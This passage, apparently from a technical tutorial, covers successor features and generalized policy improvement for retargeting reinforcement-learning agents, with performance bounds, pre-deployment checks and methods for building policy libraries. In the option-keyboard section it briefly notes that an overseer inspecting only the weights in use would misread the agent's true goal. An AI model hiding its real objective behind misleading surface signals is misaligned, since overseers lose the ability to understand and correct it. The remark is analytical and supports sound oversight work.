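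In 2018, Barreto and colleagues moved the object-collecting problem into three dimensions. The agent moved around a room with five TVs, five balls, five hats and five balloons, and saw only what was in front of it, as an 84 × 84 pixel image. When it touched an object, the object disappeared and another of the same type appeared somewhere else. Each episode lasted a minute. The agent trained on four base tasks, each rewarding one type of object, and then faced nine new tasks. Some of the new tasks had only positive rewards, some only negative, and some a mixture, such as 1 for the first type, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest.

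In each new task, the agent that used GPI alone only had to estimate w, and it performed well almost immediately. The rival agents had to learn the task by reinforcement learning, which takes hundreds of millions of steps in this environment, though on some tasks they eventually matched or outperformed the GPI agent. The GPI agent also did well when some objects carried negative rewards, in some cases much better than its rivals, although it had never trained on negative rewards.

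The five-state world shows how an agent can avoid things without having learned to. When w = (−1, −1), food and water are both harmful. From S, entering A or B is worth −1, while going to M is worth −0.81, because the stored policies would only reach a room two steps later. From M, entering C is worth −1.5 and going back is worth −0.9. The GPI agent picks the move that postpones the harm at every step, so it walks back and forth between S and M forever and earns 0, which is the best possible. Each stored policy would have earned −1 from S.

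The agent does not always handle avoidance this well. Another version of the 2018 agent learned a policy for the new task while it acted and added this policy to its library. When all the rewards were positive, the addition made almost no difference, and the agent soon went back to alternating among the four original policies. On tasks with negative rewards, the agent gradually switched to the new policy and its score rose, so the original four had left room for improvement. Barreto and colleagues found the same in a simpler setting, a 10 × 10 grid with coffee and food. An agent with one policy for seeking coffee and another for seeking food could immediately seek coffee while avoiding food. Q-learning started far behind on that task but eventually did better.

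The 2018 team also trained an agent on base tasks whose rewards did not distinguish between the third and fourth object types. The agent did worse on some goals that gave those types different rewards, but the effect was generally small.

### Choosing new weights along the way

With a fixed w, the agent's preferences never change. Carvalho and colleagues mention tasks in which the agent should avoid an object at some moments and approach it at others. No fixed w over simple object features can express this. One remedy is to let a second learner change w during the task.

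In *The Option Keyboard*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021) divide the agent into two layers. The upper layer, called the player, chooses a weight vector and passes it to the lower layer, which applies GPI to the stored skills. The lower layer acts on that vector until it selects a termination action, and then the player chooses again. The name compares the stored skills to piano keys, so a vector with a single positive weight plays one key and other vectors play chords.

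Each skill has its own signal, which it treats as a reward, and a bonus for stopping. The lower layer stops when the bonus is larger than the value of continuing. When the player combines skills into a chord, it combines their signals and their stopping bonuses with the same weights, so each chord also has its own rule for when to end. For d skills, the agent has to store d² value functions, one for each skill under each signal.

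The agent combines reward signals instead of actions because blending two good movements can produce a bad one. For example, an agent that knows two ways to grasp an object may miss it if it blends them. If one signal rewards walking and another rewards grasping, their sum favors doing both at once, while walking minus grasping favors walking without grasping anything.

A player can close the gap in the five-state example. Suppose the goal is again (½, ½) and the player may choose a new w in every state. No positive weights will make the lower layer go from S to M, because the detour always looks worse than entering A or B directly, but with w = (−1, −1) it goes to M to postpone the harm. In M the player switches to (½, ½), the agent enters C, and the return is 0.675. An overseer who looked only at the weights in use at S would conclude that the agent was avoiding food and water, because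 the real goal is in the reward from which the player learns.

The player is an ordinary reinforcement learner whose actions are weight vectors, so it needs more training for a new goal. The stored skills stay the same, however, and the player has fewer decisions to make. In one demonstration, a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk in three directions could then move in any direction. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) combines the keyboard with skills that the agent discovers for itself, whereas a designer specified the skills in the original.

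The Successor Features Keyboard of Carvalho and colleagues applies the idea with learned features. Ordinary GPI scores actions by ψᵢ(s, a) · w. Their agent replaces w with g(s), where g is a learned function that produces new weights at every step. To keep these weights close to goals the agent was trained on, g can only select weight vectors from the training tasks and add them up. The agent trained on 32 tasks in a three-dimensional playroom, such as finding an object or placing one near another, and then had to complete several of them in a row for a single reward at the end.

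On the longer combinations, it needed at least 100 million fewer frames of experience than two other transfer methods to reach the same performance, and at least 200 million fewer when there were no shorter tasks to practice on first. In the runs with practice tasks, the methods were about equal by 500 million frames. None did well when the task required four placements. The gains over the other methods are in learning speed, and plain GPI is still the only one of these methods that acts on a new goal immediately, provided a fixed w can express that goal.

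### Better ways to learn the successor features

All of this depends on good successor features, which are hard to learn from images. If the agent learns the features φ and successor features ψ together by making both sides of the Bellman equation agree, it can reduce the error to zero without learning anything useful. For example, with a discount of 0.9, if every feature equals 1 and every successor feature equals 10 in every state, the error is zero everywhere because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Every action then has the same value under any w, so changing the weights can't change what the agent does.

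This failure is called representation collapse. Earlier remedies made the network reconstruct its input or keep its features distinct from one another, or trained the features in a separate phase beforehand. Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, replace them with two errors to minimize:

- (r − φ · w)², the error in predicting the reward, which adjusts only w.
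- (r + γ max ψ′ · w − ψ · w)², the usual Q-learning error, which adjusts φ and ψ. Here ψ′ stands for the successor features in the next state, and the maximum is over the next action.

Rewards differ from state to state, so constant features no longer give zero error. Without pretraining, the method matched or beat the earlier remedies in two- and three-dimensional mazes and with simulated bodies, all observed as images.

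The second error may work poorly for retargeting, because it depends on ψ only through the total ψ · w. When w is (1, 0), a mistake in the water component does not change the total, but that component is all that counts if the overseer switches to (0, 1). Chua and colleagues give a proof that minimizing their two errors also minimizes the original one, but the agent probably needs to train with varied weights to get every component right. Their experiments do not settle this, because the agent kept learning after each change of task.

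*Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi, 2026) changes how the agent updates its estimates. In the earlier example, the agent had an estimate of (0.5, 0) for going from M to S and a target of (0.9, 0), computed from its estimate of (1, 0) for entering A. The standard update treats the target as fixed and moves only the first estimate. The full-gradient update moves both estimates to bring the first one and the target closer together. With the same step size, it raises the first estimate to (0.54, 0) and lowers the estimate for entering A to (0.964, 0), which the agent corrects the next time it enters A. With neural networks, the standard update can oscillate or diverge, whereas the full-gradient update descends on a fixed measure of error.

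After training on a series of tasks, the full-gradient agent scored an average of 3.38 in a four-room grid, while the agent using the standard update scored 0.41. On a simulated arm, the scores were 71.7 and 38.7, and in three mazes the full-gradient agent did 24% to 39% better. Both agents took about the same time per step. These averages come from only three runs each and cover tasks the agents had trained on, so they measure how well an agent retains old goals more than how well it adapts to new ones.

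Shrirao and colleagues also prove that the method converges, but the proof applies to versions that draw tasks at random and take ever smaller steps, while the version with the best scores learned its tasks one after another. When the outcome of a move is random, the new update has a bias that the agent can reduce only by averaging over several outcomes of the same move. A simulator can easily supply these outcomes, but a physical robot would have trouble returning to exactly the same state to repeat the move.

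Both methods treat the dynamics as fixed while the agent acts on a task. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) extends the simpler error terms from 2024 to worlds whose dynamics keep changing. In those worlds, both φ and ψ have to adapt, and new learning can interfere with old.

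## Estimating how much performance the switch can cost

The shortfall, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own, is easy to calculate in the five-state world because it is small enough to solve. With a real agent, nobody knows the best possible return, so the overseer has to put an upper bound on the shortfall instead. The standard bounds have one term for each of three possible causes: inaccurate stored values, a library with no policy suited to the new goal, and a weight vector that does not reproduce the reward.

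### Errors in the stored values

The guarantee that GPI does no worse than any stored policy assumed exact values. Suppose instead that each estimated action value can be wrong by up to ε, in any state. Barreto and colleagues proved, in the paper that introduced the method, that the agent then earns at least the best stored policy's return minus

2ε / (1 − γ)

An error of 0.01 can therefore cost 0.2 at a discount of 0.9, and 2 at a discount of 0.99. The proof builds up the penalty like this:

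1. Take the highest estimated value of an action over the library. It may be too high by ε.
2. The agent's next choice also rests on estimates, which may be too low by ε. They lie one step ahead, so they add γε. Together the two errors open a gap of up to (1 + γ)ε.
3. The same gap can open again at every later step. With discounting, the total is (1 + γ)ε / (1 − γ).
4. Translating the estimated value back into the true one costs another ε, which brings the sum to 2ε / (1 − γ).

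At a discount of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the repeated gaps contribute 0.19 and the translation 0.01.

Whether a loss of 2 matters depends on the task. If an agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step, its maximum return at a discount of 0.99 is 100, and a loss of 2 is 2% of that. If each episode contains only a single reward of 1, the return can't exceed 1, so the possible loss of 2 is larger than the maximum return.

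The actual loss also tends to jump as errors grow, while the bound rises smoothly. When the five-state agent has the goal (½, ½), it values entering C from M at 0.75 and turning back at 0.45. Errors below 0.15 cannot reverse that ranking, and the agent still earns at least the 0.5 that its stored policies earn from S. Errors just above 0.15 can make M look best from S and S look best from M, in which case the agent walks back and forth forever and earns nothing. The bound at that error size is 3.

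An overseer cannot measure ε once and reuse it for every goal, because ε combines errors in the successor features with errors in w. If each successor feature is accurate to 0.01, the value error is at most 0.01 for the weights (½, ½) but can reach 0.02 for (1, −1), where the two features may nearly cancel and leave values close to zero. GPI also tends to select overestimated actions, since it takes a maximum over the library. Barreto and colleagues countered this in their floor-plan experiment by continuing to train whichever successor features had determined the action, which a retargeted agent with fixed parameters cannot do.

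A behavioral foundation model has a policy for every weight vector, so its errors affect performance differently. For such agents, *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the whole shortfall by 3 / (1 − γ) times the size of the weight vector times the largest error in the successor features. With a vector of size 1, an error of 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the bound is 0.3. It applies when the goal lies in the feature span and the agent always takes the action with its highest estimated value.

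### Distance from the goals the agent trained on

The value-error bound compares the agent with its own library, which may be poor at the new goal. Barreto and colleagues' next theorem compares it with the best possible policy:

shortfall ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) · ( φmax · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

Here φmax is the length of the longest feature vector, wⱼ is the weight vector for which the j-th stored policy is optimal, and ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two goals.

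To derive the distance term, let δ be the largest difference, on any single move, between the new reward and the reward for wⱼ. Changing every reward by at most δ changes the return of any policy by at most δ / (1 − γ). The best return for the new goal can therefore be that much higher than the best return for the old one, and the stored policy's return can drop by the same amount under the new reward. Together, these differences give 2δ / (1 − γ). Because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), δ is at most φmax · ‖w − wⱼ‖, which replaces it in the bound.

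In the five-state example, the new goal (½, ½) is about 0.71 from both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the longest feature vector, C's, has a length of about 1.06. The product of these two numbers is 0.75, and 2 / (1 − γ) is 20, so the theorem bounds the shortfall at 15. Stopping one line earlier in the proof gives a tighter bound of 10, because the rewards for A and B each change by 0.5 and the reward for C does not change, which makes δ 0.5. The true shortfall from S is 0.175. No return exceeds 1 under any of these three goals, so neither bound excludes any possible shortfall.

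### Rewards that the features cannot reproduce

Both results so far assume that w reproduces the new reward exactly. In 2018, Barreto and colleagues removed this assumption. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the reward that w expresses, and rⱼ the reward for the j-th stored goal. Then

shortfall ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) · ( max|r − r̂| + minⱼ max|r̂ − rⱼ| + ε )

The new first term is the misfit, the largest error of the linear fit on any move. It has a factor of 2 because the best return under r can exceed the best return under r̂ by up to misfit / (1 − γ), and the agent's own return can drop by up to the same amount when the true reward replaces the fitted one. The other two terms are the earlier reward-distance bound and value-error penalty.

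This result applies to every reward, and Barreto and colleagues take it to suggest that performance should degrade gracefully as goals move away from the feature span. At a discount of 0.9, a misfit of 0.01 everywhere adds only 0.2 to the bound on lost performance. But for the earlier goal, which makes A, B and C worth 1, 0 and 2, the least-squares fit is off by 1 on C's reward, so the misfit term alone adds 20.

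The library can also be unsuitable even when its base tasks can reproduce the new reward. Barreto and colleagues imagine replacing the positive rewards in their base tasks with negative ones. The new base tasks can express the same rewards as before, but standing still is optimal in all of them. GPI would therefore have few useful policies to choose from when the overseer wants something collected. The misfit would be zero, but the distance term would be large.

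### Why the figures are so large

The factor 1 / (1 − γ) comes from assuming that the worst difference recurs on every move forever. In the five-state world it can occur at most once, because entering a room ends the episode. The assumption can hold in other environments. Suppose an agent can stay in either of two rooms forever, its old goal gave no reward in either, and the new goal gives a reward of 0.5 per step in the first and −0.5 in the second. A stored policy that stays in the second room gets 1 less per step than one that stays in the first, or 10 less in total at a discount of 0.9, which is the maximum loss the reward-distance form allows for following that policy.

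The bounds also take the worst case over all states, including those that neither the agent nor the best policy ever enters. The Cauchy–Schwarz step adds slack because it treats the features of C and the change in weights as if they pointed the same way, but the change from (1, 0) to (½, ½) has no effect on C's reward. The distance bound can also be large when the best policy stays the same. For example, doubling the weights from (1, 0) to (2, 0) doesn't change the best policy, but the bound allows a shortfall of about 21. An overseer can avoid this last problem by rescaling the stored weight vectors before comparing them.

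*SF-DQN* (Zhang, Fernando and colleagues, 2024) reduced the factor in the distance term from 2 / (1 − γ) to 2γ / (1 − γ). Its version compares action values, where both policies start with the same action and can differ only afterwards. In the example, this lowers 15 to 13.5.

They also measured how an agent's score fell with distance in a synthetic environment. The normalized average reward was 0.986 when the old and new weight vectors were 0.01 apart, 0.965 at 0.1, 0.827 at 1 and 0.717 at 10. Over this range the distance term grows a thousandfold, but the score fell by only about 27%. The agent kept learning the new task during the experiment, so an agent that is only retargeted might do worse. Still, distance seems more useful for ranking goals by risk than for predicting the size of a loss.

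### Counting where the two policies go

In the bound that motivated BLS, Tu and colleagues replace the horizon factor with a measure of how differently two policies behave. Let π be the best policy for the true reward r, and π̂ the best policy for the reconstructed reward r̂. For each state, take the difference between the discounted number of visits under the two policies, and add up the absolute differences. Then

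loss from following π̂ ≤ (visitation mismatch) × (largest reward error)

where the mismatch is the largest such sum over all starting states. The loss is zero if the rewards match, and also if the policies visit the same states, however wrong the reconstructed rewards are.

The proof is short enough to follow with numbers. Let r be the goal (½, ½) and r̂ be the food goal (1, 0). From S, the food policy visits A, while the best policy visits M and then C one step later.

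1. Multiply each difference in visits by the reward error in that state. Food alone overstates A's reward by 0.5 and gets C and M right, so the total is 0.5.
2. Subtract the advantage of the food policy under the food goal, where it earns 1 and the other policy earns 0.675. This gives 0.5 − 0.325 = 0.175, the exact loss.
3. Drop the advantage, which can never be negative because π̂ is optimal for r̂. The bound is now 0.5.
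4. Replace every reward error with the largest one. The differences in visits are 1 for A, 1 for M and 0.9 for C, or 2.9 in all, so the final bound is 2.9 × 0.5 = 1.45.

A GPI agent with exact values does no worse than the food policy, so its shortfall is also at most 1.45. This bound is still twice the highest possible return for this goal, but it is much tighter than 10 or 15. The mismatch is at most 2 / (1 − γ), and it reaches this value only when neither policy's episode ends and the two policies never visit the same state.

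The overseer cannot calculate the mismatch before the switch, because it depends on which states the best policy for the new goal would visit, and the overseer would need that policy to know this. BLS therefore uses a substitute target, the order in which w ranks the states. Tu and colleagues describe the link between similar rankings and similar visits as an empirical observation without a guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the agent has the optimal policy for r̂. A pretrained agent has only an approximation, which can add to the loss.

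### Upper and lower limits from stored tasks

A more practical approach uses the values the agent has already learned. Nemecek and Parr (2021), in *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, consider a new reward that is a sum of stored rewards with nonnegative coefficients αᵢ. If Vᵢ(s) is the best return from state s on stored task i, the best return V(s) on the new task satisfies

V(s) ≤ Σ αᵢVᵢ(s)

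This holds because no policy can collect more of reward i than the policy that is optimal for reward i alone. Re-scoring the stored policies gives a lower limit, which is the highest return among them.

For (½, ½) in the five-state world, the upper limit from S is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 and the lower limit is 0.5, so an agent with exact values has a shortfall of at most 0.5. Value errors widen these limits but are not multiplied by 1 / (1 − γ). Errors of 0.01, for example, move the limits to 1.01 and 0.49. When the values contain errors, the lower limit applies to an agent that follows the best stored policy throughout. A GPI agent that chooses again in every state can still incur the larger penalty given at the start of this section.

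The same argument works for each action separately, and this gives tighter limits and shows where a better route might be.

| Move | Lower limit | Best possible | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S to B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S to M | 0.405 | 0.675 | 0.81 |
| M to C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| M to S | 0.45 | 0.6075 | 0.9 |

The agent's best option from S is worth at most 0.81, so its shortfall there is at most 0.31. Entering A or B is worth at most 0.5, so any better option must go through M.

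Nemecek and Parr use the limits to decide whether an agent should train a new policy. They divide the gap between the upper and lower limits by the lower limit, and train only if the result exceeds a threshold. In the example, the state's upper limit of 1 and lower limit of 0.5 give a ratio of 1, so an overseer who tolerates a 10% loss would order training. When several combinations of stored tasks produce the new reward, a linear program (a standard optimization method) finds the one with the lowest upper limit.

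One test of this method used a grid world with 12 base tasks and 1,573 mixtures of them, in 10,000 random orders. With a threshold of 10%, the agent avoided training about two thirds of the policies. In a second grid, where each cell combined several types of terrain, it avoided training about a third with a threshold of 1%. On a simulated arm, the stored policies were often much closer to optimal than the upper limits indicated, so the agent trained more than it needed to.

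In the first grid, the upper limit from Barreto and colleagues' distance bound exceeded Nemecek and Parr's by much more than the gap between Nemecek and Parr's own limits. Nemecek and Parr also show that the distance bound is close to the best anyone can prove from the reward functions alone. Their limits are tighter because they also use how much reward the agent can get on each stored task.

Requiring nonnegative coefficients excludes many ordinary goals, such as finding food while staying dry. *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2022) extended the limits to any linear combination. When a coefficient is negative, collecting less of that reward is better, so the upper limit uses the lowest possible return on that task. For w = (1, −0.5), the lowest return on the water task is 0, so the upper limit from S is 1. The agent earns 1 by entering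 A, and the two limits together prove that it has no shortfall. The distance bound allows a shortfall of more than 10.

The limits become loose when a stored task has very negative rewards. When no better estimate of the lowest return is available, Kim and colleagues use the lowest reward divided by 1 − γ. With a lowest reward of −1, a discount γ of 0.9 and a coefficient of −0.5, this estimate adds 5 to the upper limit. They suggest learning the lowest returns during training instead.

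Their method, constrained GPI, also uses the limits to correct the agent's choices. It applies to networks that estimate successor features for any weight vector, including vectors far from those in training. Before comparing actions, the agent raises any value estimate below the lower limit to that limit and reduces any estimate above the upper limit to that limit. For example, if a network's estimate for the move from S to A were 0.9, the agent would use the upper limit of 0.5 instead.

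Kim and colleagues tried this in an 11 × 11 grid with 20 objects. They trained agents to collect one class of object at a time, then tested them on every combination of wanted and unwanted classes. With two classes, the lower limits changed 24% of the highest action values and the upper limits changed 43%. With four classes, they changed 6% and 47%. In both cases, the corrections altered about a fifth of the agent's actions, and agents scored clearly higher than with ordinary GPI. Scores also rose in a three-dimensional room, where agents trained on goals in one part had to reach goals in another. However, agents trained only on nearby goals remained poor at reaching distant ones.

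These results suggest that a network's estimates for unfamiliar goals are often outside the range of possible values. The limits catch such errors only if the stored values are accurate. They also can't improve an agent that consults only its stored policies, because those policies' values already lie within the limits, so the five-state agent would still miss the route through M.

### Whether training makes the errors small

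All of these calculations need accurate successor features. Zhang and colleagues proved that deep networks can learn them with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T after T updates, and faster when GPI can draw on a similar earlier task. Their proof requires a network that can represent the successor features exactly and starts close to the right solution. It also requires the agent's choices to approach the best ones smoothly as its value estimates improve, with a sensitivity below a multiple of (1 − γ)². At a discount of 0.99, (1 − γ)² is 0.0001. In practice, an agent's choices can change abruptly, as they do in the five-state world when the errors pass 0.15.

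Shrirao and colleagues criticize the assumptions about the starting point and exploration as too strong, and their own convergence proof uses more standard conditions. Neither proof gives the value of ε for a particular trained network, so an overseer has to measure it.

### What to measure before going live

An overseer can do much of the work before the agent acts on the new goal:

1. Check the successor features. Run each stored policy from typical starting states, add up the discounted features it collects, and compare the totals with its predictions. Nemecek and Parr suggest this kind of test, which needs to happen only once per policy. It measures the errors at the tested states, so the largest error elsewhere remains unknown.
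2. Check the fit of w, looking for the largest error on any labelled move as well as at the ranking of states. States missing from the data can hide a larger error.
3. Calculate the upper limit on the return from the starting states, and add the value errors found in step 1. If the largest misfit is δ, also add δ / (1 − γ). At a discount of 0.9, a misfit of 0.01 adds 0.1.

The overseer has to measure the GPI agent's own return in a trial, because the agent switches between policies as it goes and none of the stored predictions covers that combined behavior. The overseer should run the trial in a simulator or a restricted setting and score it with the true reward, since scoring it with φ · w would hide any difference between the two. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the average of 1,000 independent trials is within about 0.04 of the expected return with 95% confidence.

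Subtracting the trial return from the upper limit gives a ceiling on the shortfall. Deployment is justified on performance grounds if that ceiling, plus a margin for sampling error, is within what the overseer can tolerate, and if the worst individual trials are also acceptable, since an average can hide a rare disaster. The trial conditions must also match those in which the agent will work. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends the distance bound to changed dynamics, where the difference in transition probabilities adds two terms to the possible loss.

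A large ceiling on the loss is harder to interpret, because the agent may be performing poorly or the upper limit may be too high. In the five-state world, the trial return is 0.5 and the upper limit is 0.81, a gap of 0.31. Only training a policy for the new goal would show how much of that gap is a real loss. Such a policy would earn 0.675, so the real loss is 0.175, and the remaining 0.135 is the amount by which the limit overestimates the achievable return.

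## Choosing which policies to train in advance

In the five-state world, the agent loses 0.175 on the goal (½, ½) because neither of its stored policies goes from M to C. The overseer could have prevented this loss by training a policy for that goal beforehand. When there are many possible goals, the overseer has to choose which ones to train policies for, because each policy takes a full round of reinforcement learning and then occupies memory.

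### Expressing a goal and acting on it

Retargeting works only if the features can express the new goal and the library contains behavior from which GPI can build a good response. A library can lack useful behavior even when the features express every goal, as the negative-reward base tasks of Barreto and colleagues show. In their 2018 paper, they left open how to define a "behavioural basis", a set of policies that lets GPI do well on every goal.

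The harm such a library does depends on how far the rewards are from the paths its policies follow. Suppose the only stored policy walks back and forth between S and M forever. Its successor features for entering A are still (1, 0), so GPI enters A when the overseer wants food. If the food were several steps off that path, the stored policy would turn back before reaching it. Every action would then have a value of zero, and GPI would have no basis for choosing a direction.

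The set of all feature totals that an agent can collect from a given state shows which policies matter. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) shows how to compute these totals for all policies at once. From S, the possible totals fill a four-sided shape with corners at (1, 0) for entering A, (0, 1) for entering B, (0.675, 0.675) for going through M to C, and (0, 0) for never entering a room. A weighted sum of the two totals is always highest at a corner, so one of these four policies is optimal for any w. If the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, staying out of the rooms is never best, and three policies remain.

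| Weight on food | Best policy from S | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.325 | Enter B | 1 minus the weight on food |
| 0.325 to 0.675 | Go through M to C | 0.675 |
| 0.675 to 1 | Enter A | The weight on food |

Adding the policy for C to the library raises the agent's estimate of the value of moving from S to M from 0.405 to 0.675 when the goal is (½, ½), which removes the shortfall. For each of infinitely many goals, at least one of the three policies is optimal. A set with this property is called a convex coverage set, or covering set for short. Brantley and colleagues' exact calculation needs an accurate model and does not scale to large environments, so most methods look for the useful policies one at a time.

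### Training where the possible gain is largest

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, build a covering set with an algorithm called SFOLS. They adapted it from research on agents with several competing objectives, after showing that the two problems are mathematically the same. It works as follows:

1. Train one policy for each feature alone, and compute its successor features from the starting states.
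2. Find the corner weights, which are the goals at which the best stored policy changes from one to another.
3. For each corner weight, calculate an upper limit on the best possible return and subtract the return of the best stored policy. The difference is the largest gain that a new policy could bring.
4. Train a policy for the corner weight with the largest possible gain. If its successor features are new, add it to the library and update the corner weights.
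5. Stop when no untested corner weights remain, or when every possible gain is below a chosen tolerance.

Step 3 uses the same upper limit as Nemecek and Parr, who used it to judge goals as they arrived. SFOLS uses it to choose which goal to train on next.

In the five-state world, SFOLS needs five training runs to find the three policies.

| Run | Goal | Best stored return | Upper limit | Outcome |
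|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | – | – | Adds the policy for A |
| 2 | (0, 1) | – | – | Adds the policy for B |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | Adds the policy for C |
| 4 | (0.675, 0.325) | 0.675 | 0.789 | Finds nothing better |
| 5 | (0.325, 0.675) | 0.675 | 0.789 | Finds nothing better |

The last two runs add no policy, but they prove the library is complete. An overseer who accepts a shortfall of 0.12 could skip them, because the possible gain at both goals is only 0.114.

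SFOLS can ignore the goals between corner weights because each policy's return is a straight line when plotted against the weight on food. The best possible return is the maximum of many such lines, so its curve bends only upward. Between two neighboring corner weights, the best stored return follows a single straight line. The gap between the curve and this line is largest at one of the ends, so if there is no gap at the corner weights, there is none between them. The same argument works with more features.

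Alegre and colleagues prove that GPI with a complete covering set is optimal for every goal in the range, with no further training. The proof assumes exact successor features and applies to return from the usual starting states. If each training run gets within ε of the best return for its goal, the finished library is within ε of the best return for every goal in the range. These results apply only to goals that the features can express, and Ollivier treats choosing good features for other goals as a separate problem.

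The range also excludes negative weights. Alegre and colleagues present the restriction as harmless because rescaling a reward does not change the best policy, but rescaling cannot make a negative weight positive. A designer can get around this by building the sign into the feature, as in one of the paper's test environments, where a submarine collects treasure and one feature is −1 at every step.

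In the submarine game, GPI with the first three SFOLS policies reproduced every policy in the complete covering set. On a simulated arm with four targets, SFOLS reached its best performance after five policies. Training on randomly chosen goals, or on the worst-case goals described below, did not match that performance even with 15 policies.

GPI can need fewer policies than a covering set contains, because each policy's successor features also describe moves that the policy would not make. In the five-state world, the policy for C alone is enough for any goal with nonnegative weights if the agent starts at S. Its successor features are (1, 0) for entering A and (0, 1) for entering B, so GPI can choose either room when it is better than C. SFOLS does not exploit this, because it measures possible gains against the best single stored policy instead of the GPI agent.

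The other two policies are still useful. When only food counts, an agent that starts at M with just the policy for C enters C and earns 0.75, although going back to A would earn 0.9. When food and water are both harmful, with weights of (−1, −1), the same agent starting at S enters A or B and earns −1, while having all three policies would let it stay out and earn 0.

### One policy per feature

The size of a covering set often grows exponentially with the number of features. Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, propose a much smaller library, with one policy per feature. They train each policy with a positive weight on its own feature and negative weights on all the others. With two features, the weight vectors could be (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

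The negative weights make each policy avoid the other features. A policy trained on (1, 0) is not penalized for collecting water, so it may collect some on the way to food. Its successor features then include both food and water, which makes it a poor choice when the overseer wants food but not water.

Alver and Precup prove that GPI with such a set collects the highest possible total reward for every weight vector, including those with negative weights. The proof requires deterministic dynamics, because chance could otherwise make a policy collect the wrong feature. It also requires that each feature be either absent or present in a fixed amount, and that the agent be able to collect each feature without collecting any other.

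They tested this in a 10 × 10 grid with five items of each of two types. Two policies were enough for good performance on 17 goals, and adding up to three more made no difference. A library of policies for (1, 0) and (0, 1) did poorly on goals that made one type desirable and the other undesirable. The two policies also helped with goals that no fixed w can express. When a second learner chose the weights during the task, the agent learned to collect all the items of one type before any of the other.

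The five-state world violates the independence condition because room C contains both food and water. Training on (1, −1) and (−1, 1) gives policies that enter A and B from S and turn back at M, so the agent still fails to reach C when the goal is (½, ½). Discounting does not cause this failure, since without it C would be worth 0.75 and A or B only 0.5.

Another limitation is that the guarantee treats two policies as equally good if they collect the same total reward, even if one takes much longer. When Alegre and colleagues tested the method in a four-room grid with discounted returns, it performed poorly although the features met the independence condition. They attribute the poor performance to the discounting.

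Many weight vectors can share one optimal policy, so a covering set can guarantee optimal discounted return without a separate policy for each of the infinitely many weight vectors. Alver and Precup settled for total reward because they thought a separate policy for each would be necessary. One policy per feature is still attractive when the features are separate items and speed matters little.

### Preparing for the worst goal

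Another strategy is to train for the goal on which the agent would do worst. In *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) first train a policy for a random goal. They then search all weight vectors of length at most 1 for the one whose best stored policy has the lowest return. They train the next policy on that goal and repeat the process until a new policy no longer raises the lowest return. Finding the worst goal is a standard optimization problem and takes little computation compared with training.

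Zahavy and colleagues prove that every added policy raises the worst-case return, and that when the process stops, no single additional policy could raise it. GPI does at least as well as the best stored policy, so its worst-case return is at least as high.

In tests on 500 random goals in a grid where the agent collects or avoids items, the method needed four policies to reach an average return of 0.1. Training on one feature at a time needed seven, and training on random goals needed nine. With simulated bodies such as a cheetah and a walker, the method also produced very different gaits and postures, although it had no explicit reward for variety.

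The main weakness of this approach is that the goal with the lowest return may not be the one with the largest shortfall. Some goals allow only low returns whatever the agent does. Suppose the first policy in the five-state world enters A. The worst goal is then (−1, 0), for which this policy earns −1. Training on that goal can produce a policy that moves between S and M forever and earns 0. The lowest return over all goals is now 0, and no further policy can raise it, so the process can stop without training a policy for C, even though the agent still has a shortfall of 0.175 on (½, ½).

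The result depends on which goals the search includes. If the weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1, the worst goal for a library with policies for A and B is (½, ½), and training on it adds the policy for C. But this restriction does not always help. In Alegre and colleagues' tests with such weights, the worst-case method stopped too early in the submarine game. In the four-room grid, it had the best library for the first five rounds but then stopped improving, and SFOLS overtook it.

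Some of the same researchers later found that the outcome also depends on the random first goal. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) instead rewards policies directly for having different successor features, while requiring them to remain nearly optimal on one given task. When Alver and Precup compared libraries of policies on their grid, neither this method nor the worst-case method consistently covered all the goals.

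### Fewer policies for the option keyboard

An agent with an option keyboard, whose player chooses new weights as the agent acts, needs fewer stored policies. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) select policies specifically for this kind of agent. Their player receives the overseer's goal as an input and trains on many goals in advance, so it can respond to a new goal immediately.

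The method, OKB, starts with a policy for equal weights on all features and trains the player to use it. It then checks whether any action would earn more reward than the player's choice in the same state. If a fully trained player misses a better action, no choice of weights can make the stored policies produce it, so OKB trains a new policy on a goal where such actions would bring the largest average improvement. It then removes policies that have become redundant, retrains the player and checks again.

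In the five-state world, the player can produce every possible move with a single policy, whereas the covering set contains three. Training on (½, ½) gives this policy, the one for C. From S, the player can use (1, 0) to enter A, (0, 1) to enter B and (½, ½) to go to M. From M, it can use (1, 1) to enter C and (−1, −1) to go back.

Alegre and colleagues prove that the library is never larger than the covering set and that the player can use it to act optimally for every goal with nonnegative weights. The proof assumes that each training run finds an optimal policy and that the player learns to act optimally whenever the library makes this possible. The library can still be as large as the covering set, for example when the best routes for different goals lead through separate corridors.

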